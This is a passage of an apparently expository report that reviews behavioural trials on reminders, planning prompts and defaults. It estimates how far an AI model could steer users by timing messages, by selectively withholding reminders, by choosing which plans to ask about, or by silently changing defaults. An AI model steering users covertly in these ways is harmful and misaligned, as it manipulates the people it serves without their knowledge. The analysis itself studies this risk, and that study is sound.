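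An assistant that can see a person's calendar and location could time its messages much better than a pharmacy can. It might wait until the user is at home with the paperwork and has ten minutes free. In the permit example, perfect timing would raise the effect from 9 points to 20 if everyone who would have forgotten noticed the message and acted on it. The effect couldn't be larger, because only 200 of the 1,000 people intended to renew but would have failed to.

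### Repetition and annoyance

Sending more than one reminder gives people more chances to notice one. If they have a 60% chance of noticing each message, independently of the others, 84% will notice at least one of two and about 94% at least one of three. The ceiling in the permit example rises from 12 points with one message to 16.8 with two and 18.7 with three. The real gains would probably be smaller, because someone who has turned notifications off will miss all three.

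Duckworth and Milkman's *A guide to megastudies* (2022) reports that patients in the Walmart trial who got multiple messages had significantly higher vaccination rates than those who got one. But the savings trials found no benefit from sending an extra reminder to customers who were late with a deposit. The New York trial can't show whether extra messages help, because everyone in its text groups was due to get three.

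People may also stop noticing repeated messages, which psychologists call habituation. J-PAL reports preliminary signs that reminders in the Bolivian savings trial became less effective over time. The UCLA Health results suggest that some effect remains, since texts still raised booster uptake among patients who had already seen a lot of COVID messaging.

Repeated reminders can also drive people away. Damgaard and Gravert (2018), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, measured this with a Danish charity's mailing list. According to the 2016 working-paper version, 17,391 past donors got an email asking for money, and about half were due a second email a week later if they had neither given nor unsubscribed. The reminder raised the share who gave from 0.35% to 0.53%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.066), and the share who unsubscribed from 2.14% to 3.67%, which is very unlikely to be chance.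 The reminder group had 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscribers, or about eight lost subscribers for each donor gained.

In a second experiment, with about 43,500 people, Damgaard and Gravert told one group that it would get only one email in the next three months. In that group, 0.30% unsubscribed, compared with 0.49% of people who expected the usual monthly email. People were therefore reacting partly to the messages they expected in the future. Damgaard and Gravert used a model of these choices to estimate that the annoyance of a reminder is equivalent to losing $2.35 for the recipient, and that a reminder's net benefit to the charity, after allowing for lost subscribers, is $0.18 per potential donor. The dollar figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the unsubscribe rates were measured directly.

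Even at the lower rate, with 0.49% of subscribers leaving after each monthly email, the charity would lose nearly 6% of its list in a year. Annoyance limits how much influence an assistant can build up through reminders. A user who mutes an assistant because it nags about exercise may also miss its message about a tax deadline. However, people may tolerate more reminders from a source they find useful. In the California court trial, only 107 of the 2,897 clients due to get reminders opted out, even though the texts came in a series for each court date.

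### Influence by not reminding

An assistant can also influence people by staying silent. Suppose someone starts a free trial of a streaming service and relies on an assistant to tell them when to cancel. If the assistant doesn't remind them, the subscription renews and they pay for another month, even though the assistant never argued for the subscription or changed any setting.

The control groups in reminder trials show what people do without a reminder, so they give a first estimate of the effect of withholding one. The New York trial implies that withholding texts from people who would otherwise get them raises missed court dates by 8 points. At CVS, withholding the texts would lower booster uptake by about 1 point. An assistant that reminded users of some tasks and not others could steer them by roughly these amounts on each task, if the users resembled the people in the trials. A reminder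 about one task can also affect another. The CVS texts about COVID boosters also raised flu vaccinations by 0.34 points.

Withholding a reminder has a larger effect when people have little else to remind them. The Danish donors who gave almost always did so on the day an email arrived or the day after, and hardly anyone gave without being asked. Withholding every email would have prevented most of that giving, but it would have changed what fewer than 1 person in 100 did.

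In other settings, about as many people eventually act without a reminder. *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* reports a trial with staff of a health system that required COVID vaccination. Among those who complied within four weeks, staff who got a text with a reserved appointment did so a median of five days sooner. By the deadline, though, 47.2% of the text group and 47.7% of the control group had complied. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* reports a Swedish trial in which leaving out the reminders for one group made no detectable difference to vaccination. In these settings, an assistant that didn't send reminders would have had little or no effect on how many people eventually got the vaccine.

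These estimates stop being reliable once people depend on the assistant to remember for them. People in a control group have their own ways of remembering, such as a note on the fridge or a calendar entry. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have given these up. If the assistant then doesn't remind them, they could be less likely to act than someone who never had an assistant.

In the permit example, 500 people would have renewed without help, and a reminder brought the total to 590. Suppose that 300 of those 500 stop keeping their own notes because the assistant always reminds them, and that they always notice its messages. The total stays at 590 while the reminders continue, but falls to 200 if the assistant doesn't send one. Withholding the reminder now lowers the renewal rate by 39 percentage points, while a trial with people who had never relied on the assistant would have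 measured a drop of only 9. The reminder ceiling doesn't limit this effect, because it counts only people who would have failed to act before they had the assistant. If everyone relied on the assistant completely, withholding the reminder could prevent every renewal.

To measure this, researchers would have to withhold reminders from people who have come to rely on them. In *Competing Behavioral Mechanisms for Notification Timing in a Digital Health Experiment*, Deolankar, Goli and Kapoor (2025) registered a trial with part of this design. They plan to send users of a health-monitoring app one reminder a day for four weeks, then stop for at least two weeks and compare them with users who never got any. If the first group then took fewer readings than the second, that would be a sign of reliance.

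However, four weeks may be too short for people to abandon their own habits. Users may also notice when a daily message stops, and they can then go back to setting an alarm. A missing reminder for a yearly task is much harder to notice, because the user was counting on the assistant to bring it up. It also leaves no message to inspect, so a user or auditor would need a separate list of what the assistant was supposed to mention.

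## Planning prompts

A reminder works only if someone sends it at the right moment, but a plan can provide the cue to act without a sender. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer uses the term "implementation intention" for a plan of the form "If situation Y arises, then I will do X." An ordinary goal, such as "I intend to get a flu shot", specifies only the result.

In theory, naming a situation in the plan makes it easier to notice, and tying it to an action lets people start the action without deliberating again. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe this as delegating control over the start of the action to the situation. For example, someone might plan, "If I finish lunch on Tuesday, then I will walk to the clinic." When they finish lunch that day, they think of the clinic and go, without reconsidering whether it is a good day. Planning may also help because picking a time makes people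 check their diary, call the doctor's office or arrange cover at work.

A reminder is a cue from outside and can work on someone who has never made a plan. A commitment adds a penalty for failing, such as losing a $50 deposit. Breaking a private plan carries no penalty, but telling somebody else about the plan makes it a mild commitment, because not following through may be embarrassing.

### Pooled estimates

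Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests of if-then plans with over 8,000 participants. Forming a plan had an average effect of d = 0.65 on reaching a goal, on top of the effect of having the goal. An effect of that size would raise a 33% flu shot rate to about 62%.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a much larger review covering 642 tests, found smaller effects. The average effect was 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for behavior, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. An effect of 0.27 would raise the flu-shot rate from 33% to about 45%. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal and when they rehearsed the plan.

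The review's two corrections for publication bias give different estimates of the overall average effect. Trim-and-fill, which adds studies that seem to be missing from one side of the results, lowered it only from 0.36 to 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, the method that Maier and colleagues applied to nudges, lowered it to 0.15 (interval 0.08 to 0.22). The lower figure is more believable because trim-and-fill tends to correct too little when journals favor significant results. If publication bias inflated the behavioral results by the same proportion, the corrected effect on behavior would be about 0.11, enough to raise the flu-shot rate from 33% to just under 38%.

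### Flu shots, colonoscopies and voting

*Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial at a utility company that offered free flu shots at work. All 3,272 employees in the trial got a mailing with the clinic times. Some mailings also prompted employees to write down the date, or the date and time, they planned to get the shot. Nobody collected the plans. Without a prompt, 33.1% of employees got a shot at work. The date-and-time prompt raised that by 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 7.8. The date-only prompt raised it by 1.5 points, which could be chance. The control group got the same mailing without the prompt, so these gains are in addition to any effect of the reminder.

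Milkman and colleagues reported that vaccination increased with the specificity of the prompt, but their trial is weak evidence for this. The date-only and date-and-time prompts went to different mixes of workplaces. Those with a one-day clinic had no date-only group, because there was only one date to choose, and the date-and-time prompt had its largest effect there, raising vaccination by 7.9 percentage points. At workplaces with clinics on several days, the date-and-time prompt raised vaccination by 1.7 points and the date-only prompt by 0.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

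It may instead suggest that plans help most when the opportunity is brief. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern, and the 6.2-point difference between the two kinds of site has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so it could be chance too.

Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2012), in *Following Through on Good Intentions*, tested a prompt for a more unpleasant task. They sent letters to 11,918 employees who were due for a colonoscopy. Each letter had a sticky note that was either blank or had spaces for the doctor's name and the appointment date. Over the next six to eight months, 6.2% of those with a blank note and 7.2% of those with a planning note had the procedure (p = 0.037). The prompt had a larger effect on people with traits, such as older age, that respondents in a separate survey had linked to forgetting medical tests. A completed note can also serve as a reminder,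 so planning alone may not explain the 1-point gain.

In the largest trial, Nickerson and Rogers (2010, *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*) studied 287,228 registered Democrats in Pennsylvania before the 2008 presidential primary, excluding people who often voted in primaries. Turnout was 42.9% among people assigned to get no call, and 0.9 percentage points higher in a group assigned to get a call asking whether they intended to vote, what time they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Callers reached only 23% of that group, which implies an effect of 4.1 points on the people they reached.

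A call that asked only whether people intended to vote had an estimated effect of 2.0 points on those reached, which could be due to chance. The trial wasn't precise enough to show how much of the 4.1 points came from the planning questions.

### Attempts to repeat the voting result

Later voting trials have been less encouraging. *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout* (2018) describes the 2010 finding as largely unreplicated. In its online experiment during Canada's 2015 federal election, planning questions raised turnout only among people who had also received information about how to vote.

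In *2018 Ballotready "make a plan to vote" impact analysis*, Cantoni, Jo and Smith tested an online tool during the 2018 US midterms. They randomly sent 119,211 users of a voter-information website either to its usual candidate pages or to a page that also asked them to plan their vote. The planning page gave polling hours and locations, asked users to pick a time and offered reminders by text or email. The researchers matched 66,195 users to voting records. Turnout was 74% in both groups, and the estimated effect of the tool ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 percentage points, depending on the analysis.

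Low engagement can't explain this result, because probably 70% to 75% of the people sent to the planning page used its main features. If planning had raised their turnout by 4.1 points, turnout in the whole group would have risen by about 3 points. But the users were unusually keen voters, and the ordinary website may itself have encouraged some people to vote.

### The gym trial

Exercise differs from voting because people have to do it repeatedly. In 2016, researchers emailed a survey to members of a private gym in the Midwest, and 877 completed it. Half picked days and times to work out over the next two weeks. The other half, the control group, recalled their workouts from the previous two weeks. The planners then visited the gym 2.3 times on average, compared with 2.6 for the control group. After adjusting for differences such as past attendance, the researchers could rule out a gain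 of more than about 2%.

Ninety percent of the planners scheduled at least one visit. They were 21 percentage points more likely to go on days they had planned to go than on other days. But people chose days that already suited them, or moved a visit from one day to another, so the total did not rise. Their plans were also far too ambitious, averaging seven visits each.

The control group shows that users would have gone to the gym just as often without a plan. A developer who had only an assistant's logs could easily conclude that planning had a large effect, because the logs would show users going much more often on planned days.

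### Why the field effects are smaller

Publication bias could account for most of the gap between the pooled studies and the field trials. The table converts field results with yes-or-no outcomes to d. It also includes a small earlier trial of cervical screening described in The Behavioral Scientist. For the voting calls, it uses the control group's overall turnout as the baseline for the people reached.

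| Action | Rate without a prompt | Gain in points | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening, 114 women | 69% | 23 | 0.9 |
| Flu shots, date and time | 33.1% | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| Colonoscopies | 6.2% | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Voting, people reached by phone | 42.9% | 4.1 | 0.09 |
| Voting, online tool | 74% | 0.03 to 0.13 | under 0.01 |

Three of the four large trials found effects of about 0.1, close to the rough corrected figure of 0.11 for behavior. We don't need a special difference between the laboratory and the field to explain those three results. The results for the voting tool and the gym trial still need another explanation.

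Self-reported outcomes may have inflated some of the earlier results, since people who have just written a plan may not want to admit that they ignored it. Milkman and colleagues list this problem alongside small samples, high dropout and pressure from researchers who asked for the plan in person or by phone. But self-reporting can't explain the screening result, which came from medical records. The large effect in that trial probably has more to do with who took part. Only half of the women who were sent a questionnaire returned it, and those who did were already highly motivated. The trial was also small, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way.

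Motivation matters for plans, as it does for reminders. In the screening trial, the gain equaled 74% of the women who would otherwise have missed screening. The equivalent figures were 6% for flu shots and 1% for colonoscopies, where the mailings went to everyone eligible, whether or not they wanted the procedure.

The difference between one-off and repeated actions fits the gym result. Someone who skips a workout can go tomorrow, so getting to any particular session isn't very urgent. That difference doesn't explain the voting tool's result, because an election is a one-off event with a deadline.

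For voters, a better explanation is that many already had a plan. Nickerson and Rogers found that the planning call raised turnout by 9.1 points among people reached in households with one eligible voter, and had no detectable effect in larger households. People in one-voter households were more likely to answer "do not know" to the planning questions, perhaps because they had nobody at home to discuss the election with. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The two kinds of household also differed in age, sex and race, but adjusting for those differences didn't change the finding. The keen voters who used the online tool may have had plans too.

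This explanation fits gym attendance less well. Planning didn't help even the members who said they went less than they wanted because they failed to set aside time, although they had the most obvious need for a plan.

### When an assistant asks for the plan

An assistant can ask when the user will do something, put the answer in a calendar and follow up at the chosen time. Researchers have tested the question by itself, but not how much the calendar entry and the follow-up each add.

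Planning prompts don't seem to need a human to deliver them. Mazar, Mochon and Ariely used an automated phone call to ask people with overdue debts to specify a narrower period in which they intended to pay, and the prompt significantly helped them pay what they owed. An assistant might do better than a mailing or a call because it can ask while the user is already talking about the task and can detect whether the user answers. But most people in the gym and online voting trials did make plans, so a higher response rate doesn't guarantee a larger effect.

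Trials have offered calendar entries and reminders only as optional extras. The gym offered planners calendar invitations for their chosen times, but the researchers couldn't see who accepted them. There was no gain even among members who used online calendars. In the voting trial, 13,710 people signed up for reminders, probably between a fifth and a quarter of those who saw the planning page. Neither trial randomly assigned the calendar entry or the reminder separately from the planning questions, so neither measures what they add.

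Planning prompts and reminders may have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, because both work partly by bringing the task to mind. In the permit example, a reminder led 90 people to renew who would otherwise have forgotten. If a plan alone would have led 40 people to renew, all of them among those 90, asking for a plan as well would not lead anyone else to renew. The planning prompt would increase renewals further only if it helped users find a better time or deal with an obstacle, such as missing paperwork.

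None of these trials tested an assistant that asks "Did you go?" and proposes a new time when the answer is no. Following up this way could have a larger effect than a single prompt, because a missed appointment would lead to another attempt. It would also make the plan more like a commitment, since the user would expect to have to explain a missed appointment. A trial of this feature would need to separate the benefit of rescheduling from the pressure of being asked.

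The effect may also grow if the assistant books the slot itself, although a pre-booked appointment is a default rather than a plan. *Planning Prompts as a Means of Increasing Rates of Immunization* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2013) cites a trial in which automatic flu-shot appointments raised vaccination by 12 percentage points from a base of 33%. That is nearly three times the gain from the date-and-time prompt at a similar starting rate, though in a different population.

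An assistant could also steer people by choosing which intentions to ask about. For example, a user might mention wanting to book a check-up and upgrade a phone, and the assistant might ask "When?" only about the phone. The flu-shot and colonoscopy trials suggest that asking might change what 1 to 4 people in 100 do about a one-off task, if users are about as willing to act as the employees in those trials were.

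A prompt could affect when people act more than whether they act, and counting completed tasks would miss the effect on timing. *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?* (2019) describes an experiment with 780 gym members that can measure the two effects separately. In one group, members named up to three days when they were free, and the researchers picked one at random and prompted them to go then. Because the day was picked at random, higher attendance on that day than on the member's other free days must come from the prompt. Comparing the group's total visits with the control group's then shows whether the prompt produced extra visits or only moved visits from other days.

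## Defaults

Unlike reminders and planning prompts, defaults work on people who do nothing. The best-known example comes from a 2001 paper by the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, who studied retirement saving at a large American company. New employees used to have to sign up for the company's retirement plan. The company then began enrolling new employees automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund unless they opted out. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) report in *The Limits of Defaults* that 86% of new employees joined when enrollment was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

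Madrian and Shea compared people hired before the change with people hired after it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of 36 percentage points is too large for such differences to be the main explanation. Many of the employees who joined automatically also kept the 3% rate and the low-risk fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. The default therefore affected whether people saved, how much they saved and where the money went.

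### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep a preset option. The first is that changing it takes effort, including the effort of deciding what to change it to. Someone may check only that the preset option is acceptable, without comparing it with the others.

People may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. If so, the default should have less effect on people who distrust the source.

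Finally, people may treat the preset option as already theirs, so that giving it up feels like a loss. Suppose one phone plan has more data and another has cheaper calls. A customer who starts on the first plan thinks about losing the data, while a customer who starts on the second thinks about losing the cheap calls. If losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, both customers will keep the plan they started with.

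Each explanation suggests a different way to weaken a default. A one-tap switch would reduce the effort of changing it, and telling people that the setting was chosen at random would remove the implied recommendation. Neither would have much effect on someone who already feels that the option is theirs, or who never thinks about the setting.

### A savings default set by lottery

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) tested several of these explanations with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. The company gave each employee a savings account. A lottery set the starting contribution at 0% or 5% of salary, and employees could change it to anything up to 10%. A separate lottery set Roshan's matching contribution at 0%, 25% or 50% of what they saved over six months.

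After two months, the 5% default had raised the share of employees who were saving by 40 percentage points, from 28% to 68%.

| Employer's match | Saving with a 0% default | Saving with a 5% default | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 |

The default with no match brought in nearly as many savers as a 50% match without the default. Blumenstock and colleagues calculated that getting the same participation from matching alone would have cost the company about $88 per employee over the six months.

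The default had much less effect on the amount saved when the match was generous. In the 50% match group, employees who started at 0% contributed an average of 5.5% of salary, and those who started at 5% contributed 6.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing by the share who saved gives about 9.7% per saver in the first group and 7.2% in the second. People who had to opt in mostly chose the 10% maximum, while many of those already at 5% stayed there. The 5% default got some people saving but probably kept others from saving more.

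Employees knew that a lottery had set their starting rate, so they had little reason to see the default as advice. Only six employees actively chose 5%, which suggests that very few thought it was the right amount. A default can therefore have a large effect without an implied recommendation, although a recommendation might make the effect larger.

Changing the rate took only a call, visit, email or text to human resources, and 87% of employees said they fully understood the account. Forgetting doesn't explain much either. Halfway through the trial, the researchers texted some employees their current rate and the number to call to change it, but only 6 of 224 changed their rate that day or the next. Phone surveys about the account had even less effect.

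Only a financial consultation got a notable number of employees to switch, with 54 of 469 (11.5%) changing their rate afterward. The most useful part seems to have been working out how much they would save at different rates. This suggests that some employees stayed at the default because they found it hard to decide what they wanted and kept putting the decision off.

Blumenstock and colleagues explain the delay with a model of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to costs and rewards that come right away. Suppose that switching costs c in effort now and brings a benefit v later. A present-biased person multiplies everything in the future by β, which is less than 1:

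value of switching today = βv − c

value of switching tomorrow = β(v − c)

If the benefit is worth $50, the effort costs $10 and β is 0.7, switching today is worth $25 and switching tomorrow appears to be worth $28. The person therefore plans to switch tomorrow, but the calculation is the same the next day. In the trial, employees who showed more present bias in separate tests were more likely to stay at their default. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons.

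The default affected what employees later wanted. When the six months ended and everyone had to make a new choice, employees who had started at 5% were 10 percentage points more likely to keep saving. The trial didn't directly test whether employees came to treat the preset rate as their own.

### The average across 58 datasets

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 people and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

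Every study compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. The 27 points are therefore the difference between opposite defaults, and the effect of a default compared with asking people to choose may be much smaller. In an online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, which White and colleagues describe, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The two defaults differed by 40 points, but compared with having no default, making donation the default raised agreement by only 3 points, while making non-donation the default lowered it by 37.

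The results also varied a great deal. Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten could have been due to chance, and two were significantly negative. About 98% of the variation was not due to sampling error.

Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article by the same research team, suggests that people care less about many consumer choices and hold stronger, more divided views about the environment. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't measure how strongly people felt. On average, defaults had similar effects in field and laboratory experiments.

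To compare the three explanations, two trained coders read each study and rated how far its design involved effort, recommendation and ownership. Studies rated higher for recommendation or ownership had larger effects, while effort ratings were unrelated to effect size. However, the coders had to guess what participants were thinking, and the result for ownership was no longer statistically significant under a stricter analysis.

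The meta-analysis did not detect an effect of effort, but effort may still matter, because opting out was about equally easy in most of the studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast this with Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box while renewing their identity cards, but later needed a notarized statement. No study in the meta-analysis made opting out that much harder. Even with all the ratings and study features included, 92% of the remaining variation was not due to sampling error.

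It is also unclear how much publication bias affects the average of 0.68. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for it with trim-and-fill, which added eight studies it estimated to be missing and raised the average to 0.80. They suggest researchers may not bother to publish another demonstration of a large, familiar effect. But trim-and-fill assumes that results would be symmetric without bias, and it is unreliable when true effects vary this much.

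Maier and colleagues came closest to a later correction, but they reanalyzed the 2022 nudge meta-analysis, not these 58 datasets. Their corrected average effect was 0.12 for "structure" nudges, which include defaults and other ways of arranging options. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23, with an interval from 0 to 0.49, and the data favored some effect over none by about three to one. If 50% of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of 0.23 raises that share by about 10 percentage points, and the interval runs from no gain to about 21 points.

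The true average for defaults could therefore be well below 27 points. But the Afghan result doesn't depend on the average, since it comes from a randomized trial with a standard error of only 3 points. A large experiment in a similar setting is better evidence of a particular default's effect than either version of the average.

### Changing the search engine

The experiment most relevant to an AI assistant tested a default inside everyday software. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users in 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final analysis covered 1,461 people, 96% of whom mostly used Google at the start.

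The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four main groups:

- The control group saw instructions for changing their bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got step-by-step help setting it.
- The changed-default group could earn $10 by making Microsoft's Bing their default and using it for two days. Nobody then reminded them to change it back.
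- The paid-trial group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for 14 days. At the end, they had to choose a default, with the same help as the active-choice group.

The table shows Bing's share of searches among people who had used Google. Its figures for the paid trial combine the three payments and include people who turned the money down.

| Group | While payments lasted | By the end of the study |
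|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Changed default | 73% | 40% |
| Paid trial, then active choice | 60% | 22% |

Nearly everyone who was asked to choose a search engine chose Google, so asking made almost no difference. Changing the default to Bing had a large and lasting effect. Bing's share in that group fell to 50% after a week and 44% after two, then leveled off at about 40% after four.

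### Separating inattention from preference

Someone who still uses Bing weeks after the payment may have grown to like it, or may prefer Google but not have switched back. The paid-trial group helps separate these possibilities because its members tried Bing and then had to choose. The 22% who ended up on Bing mostly wanted to use it. In the changed-default group, nobody had to choose, and 40% ended up on Bing. The difference of 18 percentage points is a rough estimate of the share of people who stayed through inattention.

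More people tried Bing in the changed-default group, which complicates the estimate. About 81% accepted the two-day offer, compared with about 60% for the two-week offers. By the end, 35% of the people who had completed the paid trial were using Bing. If the same share of the 81% had chosen to keep it, they would make up 28% of the changed-default group, leaving 12 points due to inattention. But the extra people who accepted the easier offer probably liked Google more than the others did, so inattention probably accounts for between 12 and 18 points.

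A survey at the end of the study fits the higher figure. Among people in the changed-default group who had kept Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, and another 38% said they wanted to keep using it. Applied to the 40% still on Bing, the 42% comes to about 17 percentage points.

The paid trial also changed what people thought of Bing. Google users initially rated Bing's overall quality at −1.4 on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). After two weeks, users who had accepted the $10 offer rated it about half a point higher. Of those who chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had gotten used to it. A default can therefore change preferences by affecting which options people experience, which none of the usual three explanations covers.

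Allcott and colleagues used these comparisons to estimate a model of how people choose. In simplified form, the long-run share of people who leave a default is:

share who leave = (1 − φ) × S

Here φ is the share of people who never think about the setting, and S is the share who would find switching worth the effort if they thought about it. The researchers estimated φ at 34%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 41%. Even if everyone preferred the alternative, about a third would stay with the default.

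The estimated cost of switching was less than one cent per two weeks. This estimate comes mainly from comparing the active-choice and control groups. If many people had wanted Bing but found the settings page too much trouble, they would have switched when guided through the choice, but hardly anyone did. The comparison provides little evidence about inattention, which can be detected only when the default is something people don't want. A person who never thinks about the setting but would pick Google anyway is already using the search engine they prefer.

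The reverse comparison supports this. Among the 32 people who started on Bing, the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, asking them to choose a search engine raised Google's share of searches from about 4% to 18%. The group was small, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Inattention seems to matter more here than in Afghanistan, where text messages about the setting got few people to change it. Most of the searchers already knew which engine they preferred, so they only had to remember to switch. The Afghan employees had to work out how much they could afford to save, and a reminder of the rate didn't settle that.

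### What the search result means for an assistant

Allcott and colleagues also used their model to predict that making Bing the default on every desktop browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, close to the 40-point effect of the Afghan savings default. Users would be worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many who strongly preferred Google would never switch back. If browsers started with Bing and later required users to choose, Bing would gain 15 points and users would be about as well off as before. A choice screen shown when users first install Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points.

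An assistant that sets a default and later asks the user to confirm it would have less influence than one that never asks, but it could still have much more than one that asks at the start. By the time it asks, the user has tried only the option the assistant chose and may have gotten used to it.

The experiment differs from an assistant quietly changing a setting because participants agreed to the switch, learned how to reverse it, and could see which search engine they were using every time they searched. A change in which shop an assistant buys from, or which airline it checks first, would be harder to notice and might last longer. But people who discover a change they never agreed to may reverse it out of annoyance. The participants were also paid survey-takers on desktop computers, who may be more willing than most people to change software for money.

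Even a visible drop in quality may not make many people switch. For some people in the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, putting the least relevant ones first. They rated Bing lower than other participants did but were only about 3.4 points less likely to use it. That difference could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. An assistant's operator therefore can't assume that users will abandon a poor default quickly enough for the problem to show up in usage figures.

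### When defaults fail or backfire

Strong preferences limit a default's influence when people think about the choice. In the paid trial, $1 brought Bing's share to 31% and $10 brought it to 64%, but $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people hardly cared which search engine they used, while about a quarter wouldn't switch for any amount offered. People who hardly care should readily keep a default, but those with a strong preference would keep one they don't want only if they didn't notice it or kept putting off the change.

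A default can also provoke people into rejecting it. In a survey experiment, parents were asked whether they would let their sons get the HPV vaccine at school. White and colleagues report that 75% consented when they had to opt in, but only 52% when they had to opt out. Parents may have opted out to object to schools requiring vaccination. The question was hypothetical, so a real program might have had a different result. White and colleagues also cite an experiment on product settings in which defaults backfired among people who were skeptical of the seller. Users who suspect that an assistant is working for an advertiser might react the same way.

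The effect of a default may also depend on how long people take to decide. White and colleagues asked 122 people online whether they would give a 10-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity, with either giving or keeping the money as the default, and recorded how long they took to decide. In later experiments, the researchers set how long people had, giving some only two seconds. Across the experiments, defaults had a clear effect when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Short limits strengthened the effect of defaults even when people didn't know their time was limited.

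These experiments may exaggerate the role of time. Someone who has two seconds may not manage to change the setting, and 10 cents is too little for most people to think hard about. Two earlier studies found that time made no difference, though people in both took at least about 20 seconds to decide. White and colleagues also sorted ten other default studies by how long the decision would normally take. All three studies of quick decisions, such as taxi tips, found that the default worked, but only two of the seven studies of slower decisions did. However, White and colleagues picked these studies as examples and judged the likely decision times themselves.

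The default worked in two slow decisions, enrollment in the retirement plan Madrian and Shea studied and saving in Afghanistan. In both cases, people had months to opt out. Having plenty of time doesn't weaken a default if people spend none of it on the decision. This matters for an assistant that gives a user "until Friday" to change a booking, because the user may think about it for two seconds or not at all.

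Bad experiences can turn people against a default, even one that benefits them on average. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, had people choose between two options 100 times and see both payoffs after each choice. One option carried a label recommending it as the default. For some participants, the default always paid slightly more. For others, it paid 1 point less than the alternative in 90% of rounds and 10 points more in the other 10%, like insurance that costs a little each month and occasionally prevents a large loss. Over many rounds, this default was better by 0.1 points per choice:

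(0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × 10) = 0.1

People accepted the default 88% of the time when it always paid more, but only 36% of the time when it worked like insurance. In a second experiment, where the default was preselected, the figures were 89% and 33%. Acceptance of the insurance-like default fell from about 90% at the start to 38% by the third round.

Roth and colleagues explain this by assuming that people rely on a few past experiences. If someone recalls five random rounds, the chance that none of them includes the rare large benefit is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the default will look like a mistake most of the time. An assistant that backs up files every night or leaves an extra hour for the airport could lose its user's trust in the same way, because the user notices the small inconvenience each time and rarely sees the benefit.

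The drop below 50% also depended on an unusual feature of the task. The options swapped places at random, so people could tell them apart only by the label, which let them consistently avoid the default. When people can already identify the options, the model that Roth and colleagues use predicts that the default would still help slightly, raising the share choosing the safe option from 40% to 46% after 100 rounds. People also rarely get such quick feedback outside the laboratory. A retirement saver may wait decades to learn whether the default was good.

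A default can also change people's recorded choices without changing the outcome that matters. Organ donation is the standard example of a powerful default, because official consent rates are above 90% in some countries where people must opt out, and far lower where they must opt in. But White and colleagues cite a 2018 policy study by Parsons in which making donation the default didn't increase actual donation. A transplant also needs a suitable organ and a hospital that can act in time, and in many places doctors ask the family.

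Suppose that 1,000 people die in circumstances where organ donation is possible. Under an opt-in system, 200 of them are registered as donors. Their families agree to donation in 180 cases, and the families of the other 800 agree in 400, for a total of 580 donors. Under an opt-out system, 980 people count as registered, but their families can't tell who wanted to donate and who never thought about it. If 59% of those families agree, there will be 578 donors, about the same as under the opt-in system, even though 780 more people are registered.

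Appointments can have the same problem. Roth and colleagues describe a study in which automatically booking people for a repeat colonoscopy lowered the share who turned up, perhaps because they felt free to skip a date the system had picked. Automatic flu-shot appointments had the opposite effect in the trial mentioned earlier. When an assistant can complete an action by itself, such as renewing a subscription, the default determines the outcome unless the user steps in. When it can only book an appointment, the number of appointments booked may be a poor measure of its influence on what users do.

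## How long the effects last

Most of the effects described so far were measured within a few months of the nudge. An assistant may work with the same person for years, so the later effect matters more than the early one. "Persistence" can mean four different things, and a nudge can do well on one and badly on another.

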